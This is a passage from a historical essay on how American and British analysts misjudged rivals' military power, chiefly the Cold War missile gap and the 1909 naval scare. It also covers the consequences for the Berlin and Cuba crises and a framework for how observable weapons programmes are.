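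Without direct evidence, the analysts again based their estimates on factory output. The low end of the February 1960 forecast corresponded to the output of one missile plant and the high end to the output of two. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an annex to the June 1961 estimate, explains the reasoning most clearly. It estimates that one large factory could make 10 to 15 ICBMs a month after a build-up of about 18 months, beginning in early 1959. If output rose steadily during the build-up, the factory would have made 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1960 and 120 to 180 more over the following year, for a total close to the annex's figure of 200 to 300. The analysts had not found this factory, but they thought it was in the city of Kuybyshev and had narrowed the search to a few large plants.

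The small number of Soviet tests should have raised doubts about the forecast earlier. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs and had then paused. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the CIA must have missed most of the tests. In his company's experience a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready for use, so a country that had made six could hardly have 100 missiles in service by 1959 or 1960. An interagency committee found nothing to support him and guessed that his Air Force sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few to fit the forecast, but the error was in the forecast. The CIA kept it for the time being because it was too early to tell whether the Soviets had only paused or had changed their plans.

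A year later a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft also found that the Soviets had made fewer missile tests than it had expected, 25 by August 1959 instead of 30 to 40. The panel decided that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet missile launch sites, many from a list the Air Force had been reluctant to share. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and classed four others as possible. The U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, which could explain why the group found so few. But Roland Inlow, Proctor's deputy, estimated from American experience that a force of about 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers and many factories,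 and he could find no trace of them.

The failure to find launch sites was much stronger evidence against a large Soviet force than against a small one, even though the Soviets might have chosen places that American aircraft could not reach. Suppose that photographs covered 30 per cent of the likely areas. The chance of missing a single site would be 70 per cent, so finding nothing would be weak evidence against a force that small. But 160 launchers, at eight to a site, would need 20 sites, and the chance of missing all of them would be less than one in a thousand if the sites were scattered at random. In 1960 the analysts took the failure to find sites only as a sign that their search was incomplete.

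The estimators' central mistake was to assume that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers because they kept testing it. The SS-6 flew well but made a poor weapon. It was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, travelled by rail, and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. Each missile needed at least five large railway tank cars of fuel. The Soviets built one operational base for it and put most of their effort into two smaller successors. They kept firing the SS-6 partly because it also launched their satellites.

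In June 1961 the analysts still saw three possibilities. The Soviets might have finished the missile before starting on its launch equipment, so that deployment was only just beginning. They might have developed both at once and begun a steady build-up in early 1960. Or they might have deployed a few missiles early and planned a larger second phase around a simpler launch pad, which they had started building at Tyuratam in 1959. In all three cases, a build-up would have been under way by 1961. But the simpler pad was meant for a new missile, and the real build-up couldn't start until that missile was ready in 1962.

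### Sputnik, the U-2, Corona and Penkovsky

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket that could put an object into orbit. Together with the August test, it left no doubt that Soviet missiles could one day reach the United States. But it gave no evidence of how many missiles the Soviets would build, and it may have led analysts to overrate the SS-6 as a weapon.

The U-2 took much sharper pictures than the early satellites did. It photographed Tyuratam in August 1957, within days of the ICBM announcement. But each flight covered only a strip of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because the Soviet government had protested and he did not want to provoke it. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, after which the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Powers's targets had included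 suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter think that photographs would have identified launch facilities at both sites, and that those of Yur'ya might have pointed to a new missile more than a year before the Americans corrected their forecasts.

Corona, a secret satellite programme, replaced the U-2 flights. Its first successful camera mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though in less detail. They contained no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs, but a single mission could not prove there were none. The next successful mission, in December, photographed Plesetsk. In the summer of 1961, better pictures revealed new launch sites under construction at Yur'ya and elsewhere. Satellite pictures could not show the inside of a factory or what Soviet leaders planned, and even in September 1961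 the analysts could not say for certain whether there were launchers at Plesetsk.

Some of the missing information about Soviet plans came from an accident. In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Starting the following day, American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam, and then a three-month halt in launches. They slowly worked out that a new type of ICBM had exploded on the pad. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing a successor to the SS-6, so they had an obvious reason not to build many SS-6s.

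Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a great ICBM force that hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Penkovsky could report what senior officers said and hand over secret documents, but he had no list of launchers, and the CIA could not rely on one man's word for something so important. Analysts cut their figures in the June estimate but did not accept that the force was tiny.

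By September the satellite pictures supported him. The new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, published in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), contains a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The analysts now believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had positively identified three launch complexes under construction, the most advanced of which had eight launchers.

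They also began to base their forecasts on a count of construction sites, plus an allowance for those they had missed, instead of on what a factory could produce. For the low forecast, they assumed that the Soviets would have started eight complexes of eight launchers each by the end of 1961. Those 64 launchers and about 10 existing ones made a total of roughly 75. For the high forecast, they assumed twelve complexes, which would have 96 launchers, and 25 existing launchers, for a total of about 125. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91. Because a launch complex took about two years to build, anyone who could see the construction sites of 1961 could make a fair forecast for 1963.

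### Why Eisenhower could not publish his evidence

Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap since 1958. When politicians began to talk about it, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the Soviet bombers in the earlier estimates. Goodpaster read those estimates and reported that they had rested on assumptions about production rates and a second factory that never appeared. That August Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and a former secretary of the Air Force, told the president that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet missile programme. Eisenhower answered that Symington's sources could not know everything that the top intelligence officials knew. He was thinking of the U-2 and the radar in Turkey, but he did not mention either.

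Eisenhower could not publish the U-2 photographs without admitting that American aircraft were flying illegally over the Soviet Union. The Soviet government already knew about the flights, but admitting them publicly would have openly challenged Moscow. Publication would also have shown the Soviets how capable the cameras were. Hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies knew about the aircraft, and nobody in Congress did. When the CIA lowered its bomber figures in 1956, some members of Congress suspected its motives because they could not see what had changed.

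The photographs taken before the end of 1960 would not have settled the argument. They showed a test range, some bomber bases and a lot of empty country, and a critic could always answer that the missiles were somewhere else. Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the missile gap but no proof.

Secrecy also helped the highest forecasts spread. Symington and most of his colleagues heard only the Air Force's figures. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the NIEs to private contractors, including the RAND Corporation, so the RAND strategists who advised the Air Force got their numbers from the Air Force alone. When they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles, they thought they were being cautious. They did not know that the Army and the Navy expected the Soviets to have only about 50 by mid-1961.

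### Competing explanations of the error

CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". This view blames missing data for the error, and there is a lot of truth in it. The Soviet government was extremely secretive, withholding the names of its test ranges and moving missile equipment at night. Because the true figure was four, any large error also had to be an overestimate. But missing data explains why the analysts were unsure, not why they chose 400 instead of 50. In mid-1960 the Army and Navy had seen the same evidence as Dulles and forecast half as many missiles for 1963 as he did.

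Soviet deception may explain part of the difference between the estimates and the actual numbers. In early 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June of that year Proctor and Inlow accepted this as fact. But the boasts reinforced the forecasts more than they created them, because the November 1957 estimate already included the figure of 500. For bombers, the evidence of deception is the unconfirmed story of the repeated fly-past.

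The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, since it would operate most of the American bombers and missiles built in response. Its forecasts were always the highest, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries, which no photograph could disprove. The Air Force was also the last to accept lower estimates. In September 1961 it still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers, partly because it thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country without them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* also points to election politics, which rewarded candidates for raising the alarm.

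But self-interest cannot fully explain the forecasts. Neither the CIA nor the State Department bought missiles, yet the CIA's forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high, and in June 1961 the State Department estimated that the Soviets already had 75 to 125 launchers, a higher figure than the main estimate gave. The low forecasts were not necessarily the result of better reasoning either. The head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, and with that outlook he would have made a low forecast whatever the evidence.

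Bias explains more of the pattern. The Strategy Bridge blames mirror-imaging, which means expecting a rival to act as one would oneself. The United States had relied on long-range bombers for years and the Soviet Union had not, so American habits were a poor guide to Soviet ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) likewise treats the missile gap as a case of cultural and cognitive bias. The best evidence for this view is that when tail numbers and photographs undermined the forecast of 500 bombers, the analysts forecast 500 missiles instead and kept their belief about what the Soviets wanted. The estimators also meant to lower their forecasts gradually, which gave the old figures more weight than the evidence justified.

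Any bias toward exaggerating the Soviet threat was not permanent. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that the United States later underestimated the Soviet missile force for much longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. As a RAND strategist, he had warned in 1959 that Soviet missiles might destroy American bombers on the ground, so he had his own warnings to defend, but his point is a good one. A fixed tendency to exaggerate would not produce a long run of low forecasts, though analysts embarrassed by their earlier overestimates might well have overcorrected.

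British estimates allow a nearly controlled comparison. British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence, much of it probably identical, but judged the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than the Americans did, so the evidence alone cannot explain the American error. However, for most of the period the British did relatively poorly on the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could reach Britain and Western Europe. The two countries' analysts held different assumptions about Soviet behaviour, which both were slow to change, and the British assumptions happened to suit ICBMs.

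In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist who had worked on the estimates, wrote a paper on the missile gap for the CIA director's possible use. He accepted that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force but argued that the NIEs had contributed to the crisis without causing it. He blamed the shock of the Soviet successes in 1957 and the politicians who compared estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones, a comparison the agencies themselves had not made.

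Stoertz was defending his own office, and only the first half of his argument is convincing. Sputnik would have frightened Americans whatever the estimates contained, but the gap was the difference between the estimated Soviet force and the planned American one. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready in 1960 and 65 in 1961. Those plans looked disastrous beside a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, but would have meant an American lead if the forecast had been four launchers.

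## How the two false gaps affected bargaining

American forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles were badly wrong from 1955 to 1961. No war followed, but the errors affected how the two governments dealt with each other, most visibly in the dispute over Berlin and in the number of missiles the United States built.

### Khrushchev's missiles and Berlin

On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. If they refused, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into the city. Soviet and East German forces surrounded West Berlin, and its small garrisons could not have held it, so he did not need to bluff about the local balance. He used the threat of missiles to deter the West from fighting its way in. In June 1959 he told Averell Harriman,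 a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically. He also threatened the European members of NATO, which the Soviet Union could hit with shorter-range missiles that it really had.

In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali argues that Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage of it. Soviet records show the leadership discussing apartment blocks whose balconies were collapsing. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and put the money into missiles that would take years to arrive, and his boasts covered the delay. His bluff fits the weak state's incentive to misrepresent its strength, though his motive was defensive as well as greedy. Another panellist, John Prados, pointed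 out that the Soviets had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the National Intelligence Estimates, so Khrushchev may have been able to check whether the bluff was working.

The Western powers gave away little, unlike the state in the earlier offer example, which overrates its rival's present strength and keeps the peace but gives too much away. They kept their troops in Berlin, and the deadline passed in May 1959 without a treaty. Khrushchev got a foreign ministers' conference, a tour of the United States and Eisenhower's admission that the situation in Berlin was abnormal. He set a new deadline when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, and in August East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. The West did not try to stop it, but that is weak evidence that the missile claims had worked, because the Wall closed off a part of the city that the Soviets already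 controlled.

American leaders also overestimated the future growth of Soviet strength much more than its current level. In November 1958 American analysts expected the Soviets to have 100 ICBMs within a year or two, but they did not think a large force already existed, and the United States had many more long-range bombers. A Soviet bluff about present strength was therefore less credible than the later phrase "missile gap" suggests.

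The bluff probably had more effect on what American presidents could say. Naftali asks how a president without good intelligence could tell the public that an adversary was bluffing and survive politically, especially when that adversary was acting as if he were ahead.

### The American build-up

The United States responded to the supposed gaps mainly by arming. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that it started or accelerated at the same time after the Soviet successes of 1957. Naftali thinks Khrushchev failed to see that his boasts were encouraging the Americans to make the balance worse for him. In the offer example, a weak state loses nothing by claiming to be strong, but Khrushchev's claims later hurt him by prompting the United States to build missiles.

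Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. He blamed Soviet progress on "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" under Eisenhower. Keeping the estimates secret did little to restrain such attacks. Prados describes a congressional hearing in early 1960 at which CIA director Allen Dulles refused to discuss the latest estimate. It gave the Soviets about three times as many ICBMs as the United States, which had 12. Senator Symington asked Dulles to divide 36 by 12. By Prados's account, the *New York Times* reported the next day that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

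Kennedy won by about 113,000 votes out of more than 68 million, so almost any issue could have decided the election. The country was also in a recession and the president was ageing, so nobody can isolate the effect of the missile gap. Not all of Kennedy's defence promises followed from the gap, since he also wanted larger conventional forces and less reliance on nuclear weapons.

In office, Kennedy sped up the Polaris missile submarine program and expanded production of the Minuteman, a new ICBM. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defense, recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later reduced its request to 2,000. After months of dispute, he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended 1,000. By 1967 the United States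 had 1,054 ICBMs, including those 1,000 Minutemen, and 656 missiles on submarines. The difference between this ICBM force and the 65 Atlas missiles planned in late 1957 does not measure how many missiles the belief in a missile gap added, because the 1957 plan was for an earlier date and an earlier weapon.

The missile gap cannot directly explain the figure of 1,000, because Kennedy's officials settled on it when they already knew, or were quickly learning, that the United States was ahead. According to Naftali, Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles if the Soviets had so few. The answer was that the Soviets might begin a major programme the next day and be ahead four years later. So a forecast of Soviet growth was still driving the build-up after the earlier forecast had proved wrong. Gilpatric also thought the Air Force feared losing ground to the Navy, which had Polaris.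 The Air Force would probably have asked for a large force even if there had been no talk of a missile gap, but years of public alarm made it harder for Kennedy to approve a small one.

In a secretly recorded conversation, McNamara later told Kennedy that "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic" people in the Pentagon had created a myth that did the country great harm. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

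Kaplan raises the possibility that the American build-up led to the Soviet one that followed, but notes that others think the Soviet Union would have built as many missiles anyway.

### Talk of preventive war

A state that overrates its rival's growth should feel pressure to attack before it is too late. There was certainly talk of attacking the Soviet Union. In *The Cold War and After*, Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war during the Cold War was much stronger than many scholars have realised, according to a set of reviews published under the same title (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012). He admits that the evidence changed his own mind. Gentile also finds the idea widespread in post-war American planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

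In 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, openly suggested that the United States should consider starting what he called a war of aggression for peace. Time's *Background For War* recounts that Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force lost his post that year for a similar proposal.

Under Eisenhower, the discussion became private. *NSC 153*, a 1953 National Security Council policy paper, rejected "both preventive war and isolation". That September, however, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of an endless arms race might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment for itself. This resembles Powell's argument that a state may fight because deterrence is too expensive to maintain. Vermont Public's *Preempt or Prevent* reports that when Eisenhower received a proposal for preventive war, General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief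 of staff until mid-1955, told him it was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded", and Eisenhower refused it. Papers Past's *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* records that in August 1954 Eisenhower publicly dismissed preventive war as ridiculous and unthinkable.

In a memorandum to the secretary of defense on 23 June 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) said they expected the Soviets to neutralise American atomic superiority late in the period covering fiscal years 1956 to 1959. Until then, they wanted the United States and its allies to press their demands on the Soviet Union and warn that further aggression would endanger the regime's survival. They also wanted to stop negotiating over disarmament and other world issues until Soviet behaviour changed. But they did not propose an attack. A state that expects to decline can also use its remaining strength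 to bargain harder, which also risks war.

All of this happened before Soviet Aviation Day in July 1955, and long before the missile forecasts, so the false gaps cannot have caused it. The Soviet growth that alarmed the Americans in these years was largely real, since the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953. The Joint Chiefs may have expected American superiority to disappear too soon, but that depends on what "neutralise" means, because a Soviet force much smaller than the American one could still have destroyed several American cities.

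American leaders overestimated Soviet growth more after 1955 than before, yet most of the documented pressure for preventive war comes from the earlier period. One possible reason is that a larger Soviet force also made attacking it look more dangerous. Another is that a nuclear war might have done so much damage to the United States that no forecast of Soviet growth would have made attacking worthwhile.

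Plans for preemption continued. According to Vermont Public, the CIA thought the Soviets would need about a month to ready and use their whole nuclear arsenal. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command could therefore plan to strike first if intelligence showed that they had begun. Richard Betts, one of Trachtenberg's reviewers, thinks he understates the difference between such plans and preventive war. The difference matters here because an order to attack only on warning is poor evidence of a wish to stop Soviet growth. Jervis also doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg makes them. If so, a leader's angry memorandum may reflect a passing mood rather than a policy.

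### Calling the bluff

On 21 October 1961, a month after the agencies had sharply cut their estimate, Gilpatric told a group of business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, counting short-range ones. His central claim, in the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, was that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. A surprise attack therefore could not disarm the United States, as people who feared the missile gap had worried it might. Gilpatric did not mention satellites, but he said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value (Realtime1960s, *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*, 1961).

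Kennedy read the speech in advance. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote parts of it, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, made changes. Gilpatric recalled that they wanted to convince the Soviets that the United States would resist any threat to Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to build up their conventional forces. He found his talks with European defence ministers easier afterwards.

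The administration had hinted at this before. Gilpatric told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that by February or March 1961 he and McNamara had concluded that the gap favoured the United States. McNamara said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House. The two men may have been comparing whole arsenals rather than ICBMs alone, since in June the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. By October the administration had better evidence and was prepared to make the claim official.

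Khrushchev withdrew the Berlin deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech, so the speech did not end it. The speech did not produce immediate calm either, since American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie on 27 and 28 October in a dispute over access to East Berlin. At most, the speech may have discouraged Khrushchev from setting another deadline.

### From Hot Springs to Cuba

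Naftali believes the speech helped cause the Cuban Missile Crisis. He cites Soviet records in which Khrushchev told the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, that war was now possible because the Americans would use military strength to extract concessions, as the Soviets had. Khrushchev could no longer frighten the United States with missiles he did not have, so he decided to apply pressure around the world instead. In May 1962 he decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

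The argument makes strategic sense. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962 but plenty of shorter-range missiles. Putting 40 launchers for those missiles in Cuba, as planned, would have roughly doubled the number of land-based Soviet launchers within range of the United States, without the wait for new ICBMs.

The American lead would have given Khrushchev the same reason to act even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The speech could have made a difference only if Khrushchev would otherwise have relied on his boasts for longer. He had other motives too. American-backed exiles had invaded Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he had reason to fear another attempt. The United States had also recently stationed nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. In his memoirs he gave the defence of Cuba as his main purpose and treated the improved balance of power as a further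 benefit, though he would have had reason to prefer that version after losing the confrontation.

Gilpatric told interviewers for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he saw the missiles in Cuba as an important tactical step that would complicate American policy in NATO and over Berlin, not as a major strategic move. The interview is good evidence of how one senior American understood the danger, but we can learn little from it about what Khrushchev hoped to gain. Gilpatric's speech probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision by making the Soviet weakness public, but the weakness and the threat to Cuba seem to have mattered more.

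Naftali notes that Kennedy and his brother Robert had a private channel to Khrushchev, yet nobody in the administration seems to have suggested using it to tell him they knew the true balance. A private message would have let him retreat with less humiliation. But it would not have reassured the NATO allies or American voters, and Khrushchev could have gone on bluffing them.

A simple account based on private information predicts that a weak state whose bluff has failed will ask for less. Khrushchev set no further deadline over Berlin, which fits that prediction, but he also tried to become stronger by secretly placing missiles in Cuba. This is much as Debs and Monteiro's model would predict for a state that hopes to present its rival with a *fait accompli*. The United States discovered the missiles in October 1962, before all of them were ready, and considered bombing the sites. McNamara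 and Gilpatric looked for an alternative short of an air strike, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The most dangerous confrontation of the period thus came after the Americans had corrected their overestimate of the Soviet missile force.

### Other explanations for the peace

Several other things could have kept the peace regardless of the estimates. American superiority was real throughout, and a speech printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence* credits it with preventing a wider conflict over Cuba, though the Air Force had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Fear of retaliation could have restrained both sides even with unequal forces, and *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, says Khrushchev's government believed it must avoid nuclear war at all costs. Eisenhower's private doubts about both gaps may have made him less inclined to concede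 or to strike. In *Ike's Bluff*, reviewed in The National Interest's *Gambling with the Fate of the World*, Evan Thomas portrays him as a bluffer himself, whose threat to use nuclear weapons helped keep the Soviet Union and China in check. For the years when only the United States had the bomb, *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives the most weight to the American moral aversion to starting wars. These explanations are hard to separate because most of them applied at the same time.

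Neither episode led to war, so they cannot show that misjudging a rival's power causes wars, but they also cannot show that it is harmless. The same errors might be far more dangerous between states that expect a war to be short and do them little damage. The two cases are also not really independent, because they involved the same governments and the American analysts carried their belief about Soviet aims over from bombers to missiles. The episodes are better evidence that, even without a war, a government can overestimate a rival's growth for years, the rival can encourage the mistake to protect itself, and the resulting weapons can outlast the forecast that helped to justify them.

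## How visible industrial and nuclear power shifts have been

Outsiders could often see the preparations for power shifts that depended on steel or uranium, but they were much worse at predicting what those preparations would produce and when. American analysts, for example, misjudged the Soviet missile force from 1957 to 1961, although every missile needed a factory, a railway and a launch pad.

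### Five tests of observability

The observability of a rival's power, present and future, depends on the answers to five questions:

- Can outsiders count the inputs, such as ore, factories and trained workers?
- Do the inputs predict performance, or can two states get very different results from the same ones?
- Does the finished capability show itself, as a warship does when it leaves the shipyard, or can its owner keep it out of sight?
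- How fast can it change? Other states have years to notice a slow build-up, but may learn of a fast one too late to respond.
- Do governments understand how it converts into military power, meaning how much it would change each side's chance of winning a war?

An estimate that depends on several quantities remains uncertain if any one of them is poorly known. Suppose an analyst can count a rival's factories to within 10 per cent, but each factory might produce from half to twice the expected amount. Total output could then be between 45 and 220 per cent of the best guess. A perfect count would narrow that range only to between 50 and 200 per cent.

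### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied the related question of when states can agree to limit a technology that has both military and civilian uses. They think it depends on how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration).

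If a weapon looks like a civilian product, other states need inspectors to check that nobody is cheating. But if the technology is integrated throughout a state's military and economy, inspectors who come to check one weapon will see many other military and commercial secrets. In the earlier example of hidden growth, the more integrated the technology is, the more secrets state B would reveal by letting A inspect its factories.

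To score distinguishability as high or low, Vaynman and Volpe compared military and civilian versions of a technology on four points: their physical features, how developers make them, how users deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. For integration they looked at the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit, and scored the military and civilian sides separately. They combined these points by judgement rather than by formula, and scored some technologies differently in different periods. The results for 24 technologies fall into four groups:

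| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after about 1970: the best prospects for arms control | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after about 1970: almost no agreements |

Between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for weapons and space flights, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections,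 and the two governments agreed on limits. Satellite surveillance had also improved by then, so it is hard to say how much of this change came from the clearer difference between the rockets.

In the late 1970s the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle would never be used for sabotage.

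Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, knowing which negotiations had failed, and their group with the best prospects contains only two cases, so their evidence is limited. But their distinction, unlike a simple contrast between visible and hidden weapons, explains why a state may be unable to reassure its rival even when it has nothing to hide about the weapon in question.

### Steel, factories and warships

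The Correlates of War project measures national power with six statistics: military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. It calculates a state's share of the world total for each and averages the six shares. By the early twentieth century, shifts in industrial power were relatively easy to see because the main industrial states published many of these figures, most of which changed slowly in peacetime.

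The index is worse at predicting performance from inputs. If a state's share of world steel production rises from 10 to 16 per cent and nothing else changes, its score rises by one percentage point, whether the state uses the steel for bridges or battleships.

Vaynman and Volpe left factories out of their main study, which covered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but they quickly scored industrial manufacturing as low in distinguishability and high in integration, the same as drones. The peace treaty after the First World War limited German arms production, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. Allied inspectors tried to separate machinery for making weapons from general machinery, though many machines could do either job. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway development. Inspectors had to make repeated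 surprise visits, which only a defeated country would have accepted.

Warships are much easier to recognise, because they carry heavy guns and armour and shipyards usually build them in plain sight over long periods. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore limited the great powers' fleets without providing for inspections. A warship's displacement is harder to judge. In the 1930s Germany declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, although it actually displaced over 40,000. Predicting how many battleships a rival will have in three years is harder still.

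### The naval scare of 1909

Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, describes Britain's attempt to predict the size of the German fleet. Germany built its dreadnoughts, the powerful new type of battleship that Britain had introduced in 1906, to a published timetable, from which the British expected it to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912. In late 1908, reports reached London that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of schedule. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, now expected Germany to have 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. Germany actually had ten in the spring of 1912.

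David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the reports of early German battleship orders as "contractors' gossip", and many historians have also doubted them. Seligmann shows that the basic facts were right. A Berlin newspaper reported the orders in October 1908, and Captain Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed them. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms firm Vickers, could not get into the Schichau shipyard at Danzig, so he walked across the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship before the official contract date. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted he had promised contracts for two ships the previous autumn, but said he had only wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after April 1909.

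The Admiralty wrongly assumed that German ships begun early would also be finished early. Its attachés had toured the excellently equipped German shipyards and watched the arms maker Krupp expand its works at Essen, which mattered because gun turrets took longer to make than hulls. The director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, concluded from this that Germany could complete a dreadnought in little more than two years. German yards actually needed 36 to 40 months. The German navy office kept changing designs during construction, and the firms with a monopoly on armour plate delivered it late. The Admiralty's surviving intelligence papers contain little about either problem.

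Slade calculated that Germany was starting its ships about 14 months before Britain ordered the corresponding ones. A British ship took 24 months to build. If a German ship took 36 months, its British counterpart would be ready only two months later, but if it took 24, Britain would be 14 months behind. The early German orders were real, but most of the danger came from the mistaken estimate of building time.

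The Admiralty also had a harmless explanation for the early orders. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later claimed to have reported in August 1908 that Germany was starting ships early to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. A letter written that month by Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, supports his claim by giving nearly the same reason. Seligmann thinks it was prudent to plan for the worst because Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships early. That is a reasonable defence of building more British ships, but not of the forecast of 17.

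In 1909 Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building warships (The Spectator, 1909). According to a question recorded in Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, the government justified four extra battleships by saying that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts in 1912, and decided that July to build them. A year later, McKenna counted only 13 German ships finished or under construction, with the next four not yet ordered (Hansard, 1910). By March 1911 he expected Germany to have 17 in the spring of 1913 and 21 in the spring of 1914 (Hansard, 1911).

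These corrections came from seeing whether ships appeared. Britain could not check forecasts of future construction this way. In Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1910), a member asked whether Britain's own information confirmed the official German completion dates for ships due in 1911 and 1912. The reply was that nobody could have such information about future events, and that "we have to accept the official dates". Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, explained in Hansard (1912) that McKenna had been speaking of Germany's potential rate of construction in 1909, not its actual rate. American analysts later confused potential with actual production in their forecasts of Soviet bombers.

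The military value of the ships was uncertain too. Both governments measured naval power mainly by counting dreadnoughts, but their main fleets did not meet in battle until Jutland in 1916.

### The Soviet bomb

It has been clear since Hiroshima that one atomic bomb can destroy a city, but the preparations for making one are harder to recognise than those for a battleship, because the same plants can produce reactor fuel and bomb material. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain the fast chain reaction in a bomb. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90 per cent.

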